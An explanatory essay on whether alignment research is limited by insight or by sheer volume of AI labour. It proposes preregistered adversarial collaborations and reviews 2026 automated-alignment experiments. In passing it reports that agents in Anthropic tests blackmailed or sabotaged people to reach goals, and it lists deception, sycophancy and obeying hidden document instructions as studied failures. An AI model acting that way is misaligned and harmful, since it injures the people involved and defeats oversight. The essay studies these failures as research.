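# Testing whether alignment research is limited by insight or by volume: adversarial collaborations and forecasts registered in advance

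## What the two sides disagree about

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field disagree about what limits progress. On the insight-bottleneck view, progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, and more incremental work does not bring them much closer. On the volume-bottleneck view, progress depends mainly on how many competent ideas and experiments people try, so cheap AI labour speeds it up. The dispute matters because leading AI developers plan to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. That plan could compress years of progress into months if volume is the constraint, but if insight is, it may produce many papers without advancing the central problem.

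An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. Before seeing the result, they agree on the test and on what each result would mean. To hold themselves to this, they preregister the study, which means that before the data exist they put their predictions and methods in a dated public record that can't be altered. Much of the work is choosing what to test. Collaborators look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. If both sides already expect that AI agents can raise a particular benchmark score, the question of whether they can is not a crux.

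### The insight-bottleneck view

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, each new researcher with the drive to lead sets off in a new direction, because the space of possible approaches is very broad and people have different intuitions about how to explore it. Assistants and operational support might double one such researcher's speed, but a second leader mostly starts a second programme. Soares also reports that he tried several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, and that none worked.

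In Soares's toy model, every promising direction would succeed, but only after thirty years of study along that path. The solution then arrives thirty years after the first person starts, however many others join. Soares grants that real paths differ in length, so extra people help somewhat. How much they help depends on how much the lengths vary. If path lengths are spread evenly between twenty and forty years, one researcher expects to need thirty years, the fastest of four expects to need twenty-four, and no number of researchers can finish in less than twenty.

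Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, once wrote that a textbook from the future might contain a simple alignment method whose parts all work reliably, but that nobody will find it in time. He supports this with an example from the history of machine learning, the activation function, which is the rule an artificial neuron uses to turn its input into an output. The field took decades to move from the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, even though the ReLU is simpler and makes deep networks easier to train.

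One reply to Yudkowsky is that an idea that takes a long time to find on average may still be found quickly. Suppose an idea takes thirty years of searching on average, with the same small chance of turning up in any given month. The chance of finding it within five years is then about 15%. With ten times as many attempts, all independent and equally good, it rises to about 81%. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a clean method needs several insights, one after another. If it needs three, each taking ten years on average, the chance of having all three within five years is only about 1%, but a tenfold search raises it to about 88%. Needing several ideas therefore does not by itself prevent volume from helping. For volume not to help, there would have to be a stretch of work that extra searchers cannot shorten, as in Soares's model, or a set of attempts that tend to fail for the same reason.

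*Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022) gives a reason to expect bad attempts. It starts from the rule of thumb that someone who has made an important scientific breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight so that listeners at once see it as the type of idea that would matter if true. Einstein's equating of gravity with acceleration passes this test easily. Ngo reviews the leading ideas in alignment, such as breaking complex tasks into parts that people can supervise, and finds none strong enough for the hard version of the problem. Loosely directed exploration often produces measurable gains in ordinary machine learning, but Ngo argues that in alignment it tends to produce proposals whose flaws nobody can spot any longer, because the pressures that push a system towards general intelligence also push it towards misalignment. If so, producing more proposals would also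 produce more that look convincing but fail.

Ngo's essay lists some exceptions to his rule. Turing machines could have looked like a complicated mess to someone hearing of them for the first time, and physicists at first thought quantisation was a trick to make the equations work. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that great insights look compelling mainly in hindsight, and that anyone who applied the rule early would discard the clumsy, unfinished ideas that lead to them. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected the comparison with science. He wrote that alignment is an attempt to make something, and that engineers solved spaceflight by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. Ngo had already acknowledged that alignment might turn out to be this kind of engineering.

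John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) focuses on the people working on the problem, and compares most of them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she doesn't know how to approach it, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier problem, produces small but tangible results, and keeps both his motivation and his funding. He argues that when this happens across a field, most of its members end up on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter. He also thinks that researchers who glimpse the hard part see no way to start and turn back to something easier within seconds. He thinks that people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist do see ways to start, and would recruit them.

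The essay assumes, without arguing for it, that most alignment work is of Bob's kind, so it is better read as a description of a mechanism than as evidence. The mechanism applies fairly easily to AI labour, because an agent whose developers reward it for measurable results is in Bob's position, and there can be a million copies of that agent.

### The volume-bottleneck view

Jan Leike set out the standard version of the opposing view in 2022, while leading alignment work at OpenAI. He proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. People would then not have to solve the whole problem themselves, which might be beyond them anyway. Leike thought talent was the scarce input, since his team had far more promising projects than people to pursue them. He also held that judging an idea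 is often easier than having it, which makes volume appealing. He asked readers to imagine picking the best of a hundred alignment ideas generated by a future language model, and then the best of a million.

OpenAI took up the plan a year later. It formed a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it "to solve the rest of the problem", as the podcast AXRP put it in episode *24* (2023).

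By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more confident. *Alignment is not solved* reports that simple interventions had been very effective at changing models' behavior. In Anthropic's tests, for example, agents had blackmailed or sabotaged people to reach a goal, and a modest amount of purpose-made training data brought these failures to essentially zero. By then Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the team's research code and running many standard experiments on its own. Leike says a series of small improvements would be enough to produce an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and builds on the results.

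Leike addresses the objection that models may lack research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. He proposes letting them try many things, including many that someone with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones. Even if taste is hard to automate, he argues, it takes up only a small fraction of his team's working time, so automating the rest would still multiply their output. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because hours spent are a poor measure of where progress comes from. Someone who thinks insight is the bottleneck would say it comes from that small fraction.

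Leike's evidence also comes from what he calls "easy mode", in which people can still read and understand what the models produce. He reports little progress on hard tasks that lack a clear measure of success, despite much of a year's work. He also says nobody yet knows how to align systems whose actions people cannot follow.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) states the volume hypothesis most directly. After nine copies of Claude outperformed two human researchers on a single well-defined problem, the company suggested that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Agents that run experiments very cheaply might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would find by judgement. Anthropic's major caveat was that it had deliberately picked an outcome-gradable problem, where a score measures success without expert judgement,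 and that most alignment problems are less tidy. Later that year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of failure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but these too were failures that public benchmarks already measure.

A person can also think that more effort would reduce risk without expecting much from automation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

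### Three claims that people run together

Arguments that insight is the bottleneck usually combine three claims: progress comes from a few large ideas, AI cannot supply those ideas, and more attempts cannot replace them. An experiment may refute one of these claims without refuting the others, so collaborators have to know which claims they are testing.

Someone who accepts that alignment needs large ideas may still expect AI to produce them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, comes close to this view. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. It would therefore be a mistake to count him on either side.

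The claim that AI cannot supply the ideas has also been made outside alignment. Battleday and Gershman (2024) divided science into an "easy problem", optimising towards a goal that experts have already specified, and a "hard problem", coming up with the problem in the first place. They wrote that the hard problem was beyond the algorithms then used for scientific discovery, because it requires continually revising concepts under poorly defined constraints. Their claim was about the systems of 2024, and new models can overturn it faster than the other two claims. It also bears on alignment only if alignment needs new concepts. Someone who shares Drexler's picture of engineering could fully agree with Battleday and Gershman and still expect a large volume of competent experiments to be enough.

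Whether more attempts can replace insight is a separate question. Someone may think that large ideas drive all real progress but arrive more or less by luck, so more attempts would produce more of them. The 15% and 81% calculation above describes this case. Someone else may see alignment as thousands of small problems yet doubt that more attempts would help, because they think something other than ideas is scarce. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) locates the shortage in institutions, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) locates it in the ability to detect errors that many research outputs share.

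Soares's argument shows how easily the claims can be confused. Soares argues that human researchers fail to combine their work because their intuitions differ. This doesn't establish whether copies of one AI model, which share their intuitions, would combine their work far better than people do or all follow the same mistaken hunch.

### Researchers between the two views

The two views are labels used to derive predictions, and few researchers fit either one exactly. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. It runs from building a steam engine through the Apollo programme to settling P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it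 is as hard as P versus NP. He calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but he also wants people to keep working on the hard parts, partly because the automated researcher must be aligned before anyone can rely on it, and partly because people who have never worked on those parts cannot tell whether it is doing that work well.

Others distinguish between kinds of alignment work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) describes three: designing and running experiments towards a given aim (empirical research), working out what the aim should be and how to measure it (conceptual research), and making a particular system more aligned (direct work). AI agents are already suited to much of the empirical research. Conceptual research, in which Cotton-Barratt includes designing benchmarks and metrics, is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable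 signal of progress. On this division, both views could be right about different parts of the field. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites a similar ranking by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which "number-go-up" research is the easiest to automate, ordinary experimental science is in the middle and purely conceptual work is the hardest. The researcher David Demitri Africa reports the view that brute force substitutes fairly well for intuition in machine learning but less well in theoretical computer science, where it is hard to check how a problem has been abstracted.

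As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run an adversarial collaboration on this dispute. A 2023 project brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, but its subject was the likelihood of catastrophe, not what limits alignment research. The nearest recent exchange is a ninety-minute debate in August 2026 between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution. A LessWrong user, gustaf (2026), published the debate in *Transcript*. The two began by taking turns to state beliefs, and the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving raised his hand high to show strong disagreement.

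## Working out what each view rules out

Neither view rules out much when stated loosely, because someone who thinks insight is the limit can dismiss any number of successful experiments, and someone who thinks it is volume can do the same with failures. Using two small models helps because it forces both people to name numbers that could turn out wrong.

### How much extra workers shorten the job

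In the first model, the time to finish a problem is proportional to N^(−λ), where N is the number of workers and λ (lambda) measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, four workers need 25% of the time that one would need. If λ is 0.2, they need about 76% of it. Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't stack puts λ close to 0. The values differ far more at the scale that AI labour makes possible:

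| λ | Time with 4 workers | Time with 1,000 workers | A thirty-year problem with 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% | 11 days |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0.6% | 2 months |
| 0.2 | 76% | 25% | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 30 years |

Economists who model research use the same exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. In the standard equation, the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, times a factor for how hard ideas are to find at the current level of technology. If effort stays constant, the time to reach a given level is then proportional to effort raised to the power −λ, which is the first model.

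Historical data don't determine λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4, but warns that duplicated work is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find, since both make each researcher less productive as a field grows. An experiment can separate the two effects by starting teams of different sizes from the same point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and watching for the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

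One weakness of the model that matters for a bet is that it treats workers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that in the standard version, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and calls this implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also questions whether any number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

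Tadepalli's alternative separates efficiency (how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). The tasks left to people limit output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour raises research output about sixfold if it can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. These figures are for AI research in general, and alignment may differ. They do suggest that how far other tasks can make up for a shortage of taste matters more than Leike's point that taste takes up little of his team's time. They also show why a bet on λ has to hold the AI model fixed, since a better model changes what the workers can do as well as how much work they get through.

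The other weakness is that λ need not stay constant as a team grows. In the version of Soares's model where paths take between twenty and forty years, the gain from having four researchers instead of one corresponds to a λ of about 0.16. Going from one to a thousand cuts the expected time from thirty years to just over twenty, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.06. Trammell expects something similar of research generally. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million workers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap and learn from each other's results. At any given moment there is a limit to how much adding workers helps, though better tools raise it. So we can't infer much about λ for four thousand agents from a value measured with four.

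Existing measurements cover only small numbers of agents working on problems with a clear score. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran up to eight agents on thirty machine learning competitions and recorded where their entries would have ranked. Four agents reached in 3 hours the average rank that one agent reached in 24, at about the 57th percentile. Four times the labour therefore cut the time to an eighth, a greater speedup than λ = 1 allows. The standard errors were nearly four percentile points, so these results can't give a precise value for λ, but it was clearly far above 0.2. After 24 hours, however, eight agents were only 0.6 points ahead of four. Sharing solutions also improved the final rank. Without it, eight agents progressed faster than one but levelled off at about the rank that the single agent eventually reached.

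In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, and brought no gain on the fourth. On the task with the 21% gain, the second half of the budget improved their best score by only 1.2%. Letting the agents communicate did not remove the plateau.

### Breakthroughs as rare draws

The second model suits people who think progress comes in jumps. Each attempt has the same small chance p of producing a breakthrough, so the chance of at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 attempts, that chance is about 63% if p is 1 in 10,000 and about 0.1% if p is 1 in 10 million.

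Ten thousand is a realistic number. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, trying to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Most of these runs were presumably small adjustments rather than independent attempts at a new idea. If a laboratory could make independent attempts at that pace, it would wait an average of two weeks for a breakthrough with p at 1 in 10,000, and about 38 years with p at 1 in 10 million. A hundred times as many agents would cut the 38 years to less than five months.

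If workers draw independently, the average wait is proportional to 1/N however small p is, so λ = 1 in this model. Someone can hold the insight-bottleneck view because they think λ is low or because they think p is tiny. Showing that a hundred agents work a hundred times as fast as one would refute the claim that λ is low, but not the claim that p is tiny.

The two views predict the same thing when p, the chance that a single attempt produces a breakthrough, is not tiny and people recognise a breakthrough as soon as it appears. If p is 1 in 10,000, for example, people on both sides expect 10,000 independent attempts to succeed about 63% of the time. They differ only in whether they say that success depends entirely on a rare insight or entirely on the number of attempts.

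Mathematics in 2026 came close to this situation. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture on unit distances. The proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, which most people would call an insight. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the argument the same day. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the proof, he would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation. The mathematicians could judge the proof without settling whether the model had been insightful or had merely tried a lot of things.

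*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a more controlled example. It gave five AI models 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and software checked every proof. The newest model, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Astra's chance of success was about 3% per attempt, averaged over the problems, while the others' chances were too low to produce a success in 68 attempts each. The value of p depends on both the model and the problem, and it can rise sharply from one release to the next.

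Averages over many problems can also mislead. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied an older language model that succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems. Its solve rates on the individual problems imply that ten tries at each would solve 61% of them, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to fail on the same ones. Someone who thinks insight limits alignment research would say that the core of alignment is like those 44 problems, and that we can learn nothing about it from success on the rest.

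Copies of one model may also start from the same wrong guess, in which case 10,000 attempts amount to far fewer independent ones. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current AI systems and argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Whether anyone would recognise a breakthrough

In the models so far, somebody always notices when an attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that 10,000 attempts contain one true breakthrough, and that reviewers accept 90% of true breakthroughs and 1% of the other attempts. On average they will accept about 100 false breakthroughs and 0.9 true ones. If someone acts on one of the accepted attempts at random, there is less than a 1% chance that it is the real breakthrough.

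More volume does not help. A hundred thousand attempts would contain about ten true breakthroughs, of which the reviewers would accept nine, along with about 1,000 false ones. Iyengar gives the general formula for this ceiling. If reviewers accept a share τ of correct proposals and a share f of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted proposals that are correct is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

and the number of attempts does not appear in it. For accepted proposals to be right half the time, f has to be about as small as p. In the example, reviewers could afford to accept only about one false breakthrough in 11,000, which is roughly 110 times stricter than accepting 1%.

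Repeated review would solve this if reviewers made independent mistakes. Requiring two to agree would leave about one false breakthrough for every 0.81 true ones, and requiring three would leave about one for every 73. But real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with AI judges on the mathematics benchmark, but not on a set of hard science questions.

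Early work on language models showed a large gap between how often they produce a correct answer and how often that answer can be identified. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems on which at least one of a model's answers was correct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Picking the most common answer did not reliably identify the correct one, and by Iyengar's account that method's accuracy stays near 43%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) added a penalty for accepting a wrong answer and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the expected harm from false acceptances outweighed the gain. Its problems were short programming exercises. In alignment, a false acceptance could mean deploying a system that people wrongly believe to be safe, so each mistake would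 do much more harm.

Leike's proposal to pick the best of a million ideas is slightly different, because it ranks proposals instead of accepting or rejecting them. Its success depends on the share of the highest-scoring proposals that are correct, which could be higher or lower than the share among accepted proposals. If Ngo is right that alignment research tends to produce proposals whose flaws nobody can spot, such proposals would collect at the top of the ranking.

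Sifting can work when experts have firm standards. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 mathematical conjectures that a public database listed as open. They ended up with thirteen that the system had addressed, five with solutions that appeared to be new and eight with solutions it had found already in the literature. Most alignment questions have no equivalent of a correct proof. Anthropic drew a related lesson from its April 2026 experiment, writing that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

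### The quantities to bet on

The sides therefore need separate bets on λ, on p and on recognition. The volume-bottleneck view is right only if extra workers keep speeding up progress at large scale, a breakthrough is likely within a feasible number of attempts, and reviewers accept few enough false breakthroughs that people can identify the true one. The insight-bottleneck view is right if λ is close to 0 or p is tiny. If only recognition fails, volume is wasted, but this doesn't show that insight was scarce.

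Of the three, λ is the easiest to measure and the least likely to be a crux. Most people on both sides would now expect several agents to beat one on a problem with a clear score. A bet on λ is informative when it involves a problem that the insight side calls hard and a large increase in labour, such as from ten agents to a thousand, using the same model.

People rarely have a view about p itself, so it is easier to ask how likely they think at least one success is within a stated number of attempts, on a named problem with a named model, and calculate p from the answer. Someone who answers 10% for 10,000 attempts has committed to a p of about 1 in 95,000. That implies about 65% for 100,000 attempts, unless they think the attempts are not independent. Many people will find that they don't believe both numbers, which is useful to learn before the experiment starts.

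To test recognition, the collaborators can mix proposals of known quality into the ones that reviewers see, and count how many of each kind the reviewers accept. If p is about 1 in 10,000, the false-acceptance rate has to be about that low too, and a few dozen planted proposals are too few to show that it is. Even if reviewers accept none of 300 false proposals, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

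### Explanations that belong to neither side

A test can fail for reasons that neither view predicts, and either side could then claim the failure as support. The most important of these reasons concerns how people evaluate research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because they can't check it by experiment or formal proof at the time they need to rely on it. The definition doesn't depend on how hard the ideas are to have. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because it made predictions that physicists could test. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He writes that people have a weak record of judging work in these fields, and that disagreements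 there persist for a very long time.

On Carlsmith's account, AI agents could do well at experimental alignment research and badly at the conceptual kind even if good ideas were plentiful, because nobody could train the agents to produce those ideas or pick them out afterwards. That result would therefore not confirm that alignment research is limited by insight. His own forecast doesn't fit neatly with either view. He assumes that safe superintelligence will take much more conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that does alignment research at the level of the best humans without any major advance of this untestable, conceptual kind. That system could then help with the conceptual research.

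Some readers of the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. For example, two experiments may measure how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical messenger and get one millisecond and ten milliseconds, and both results may replicate. The explanation is that one experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is, and repeating the measurements won't reveal this. Carlsmith replied that his definition concerns how people check an idea, and that once someone has suggested the explanation, further experiments can test it. The objectors answered that people can often verify an insight they are shown but can't verify that none is missing. If an AI reviewer reports no problems in a flawed paper, nobody can tell from the report that the reviewer missed something.

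The objection matters for any test of recognition because reviewers' mistakes can be discovered when a proposal they accepted fails, but may never be discovered when they reject a true breakthrough.

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a related problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one. They expect AI mistakes on such tasks to be harder to catch than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers aren't looking for those.

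Their other concern is that many pieces of evidence may share a hidden weakness. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 20%. A large volume of research can therefore make people much more confident while adding hardly any evidence.

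Bowkis and colleagues also separate two outcomes that a careless test would merge. People and agents may find no solution and know it, or they may wrongly believe they have found one. The first outcome is expected if p is tiny. The second is a failure of recognition, and it looks like success for the volume side in a count of accepted proposals. Collaborators can tell the two apart only if they later check accepted proposals by some means the reviewers did not have, such as a hidden test or a known answer.

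*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the assumption that the research is limited by AI capability, and so will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the paper is right, a laboratory could have capable agents and good ideas and still make little progress. Comparing a small and a large team of agents within one organisation, with the same access and the same reviewers, controls for much of the effect of institutions, but comparing the whole field before and after automation does not.

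### Closing the escape routes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration, but he also said, "People don't change their minds." In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls working with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, on a visual effect that they explained differently. Despite their disagreement, they could plan and interpret useful experiments. They ran many, and most succeeded, but they struggled to build a coherent theory. Good experiments do not settle a dispute unless somebody has said in advance which results would count against each view.

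When agents solve a problem, the insight side usually objects that it was one of the tractable ones, not the hard part. To prevent this objection, the insight side should choose the problem itself and write down beforehand why it is hard, what a solution would have to do, and how much a solution would lower its estimated probability that insight is the bottleneck. If its members can't name any problem whose solution within the next year or two would change that estimate, they have no prediction to test on that timescale, and it is better to find that out before paying for the experiment.

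People who think volume is the limit can explain any failure by saying there was not enough volume yet. To rule this out, they can state in advance the number of attempts, the AI model, the budget and the date after which a failure counts against their view. The second model shows how much it should count. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. After 10,000 independent failures, they should put about 27% on the higher value, and after 30,000 about 5%. Anyone who plans to stay at 50% must believe that the attempts were not really independent, or that the reviewers missed a success, and should say so at the start.

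If its prediction fails, the volume side can also argue that a better model would have succeeded, which is not unreasonable after *FrontierMath Erdős*, where only the newest model solved anything. To prevent this, the sides can agree that the bet covers one named model, or every model released before a certain date. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes a claim of roughly the right form. Africa thinks that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions, and expects AI to improve this work perhaps twofold, with no step change within eighteen months of March 2026. The claim already has a date, but to bet on it, the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a step change and who decides whether one has happened.

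## What automated research had shown by late 2026

By December 2026, AI agents had outperformed human researchers on a range of alignment problems with a clear score, and AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. The remaining disagreement is about what these results imply for the rest of alignment research, and fair interpretations depend on the details of each experiment.

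### One problem and nine agents

Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for a problem people may face later, that of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels examples. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The aim is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

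(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own workspace. They shared findings and code through a forum and sent their answers to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

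The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, and if they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so some of their gain may have come from choosing methods that happened to suit the test questions.

The agents' results depended heavily on their starting points. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine agents started without directions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers, and finished with a much lower score, though Anthropic notes that it was still almost triple the researchers' own.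 The first team's short list of directions largely prevented the problem of copies starting from the same wrong guess.

The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. The agents then did much worse than agents that ran small experiments and changed course. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. These runs were preliminary, but they are some evidence against Leike's picture of choosing the best of a million generated ideas.

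Several different methods scored well. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels to match, and scored 0.78. People on the volume side can fairly say that no single insight was necessary, and that some of the successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. People on the insight side can argue from the same facts that the problem was easy, since a method as simple as the first almost tripled the human score, and that the result therefore has little bearing on problems that need more insight.

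Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double what human tuning had achieved there. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

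A final test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) ended by saying that the results "vanished in production". That is correct, but the test was narrow. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of reading the production model's preferences. Anthropic's summary describes the transferred method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. On their account, the method that reached 0.97 was never tested in production.

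The April study is mainly evidence about one of the three claims that people confuse, that more attempts can replace insight. On this problem they could, with some human help in spreading the attempts out. The study doesn't measure λ, the exponent for how much extra workers contribute, because both teams had nine agents.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the test to ten problems. The title of its blog version includes the word "reliably", but the paper limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure. These failures include sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and revealing personal information.

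For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was a geometric mean across three to five public benchmarks, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

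For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

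Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the humans could not see a result and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans supplied about four ideas per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about one for the best of four. The unseen benchmarks show that the agents' methods work, but the agents' lead over the humans is probably smaller than it looks.

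A second experiment tested whether agents do better when human judgement sets their direction. The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This experiment is some of the best evidence for the view that volume is the bottleneck, because it tested research taste directly and found that experienced people added nothing measurable. The main limitation is that both sets of agents began by reading the same survey of published methods, as Chen and colleagues point out. The experiment therefore shows that agents don't need a person to choose among known approaches, but it leaves open whether they could manage without those approaches. When the researchers removed the survey in a sycophancy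 run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because they did this only once.

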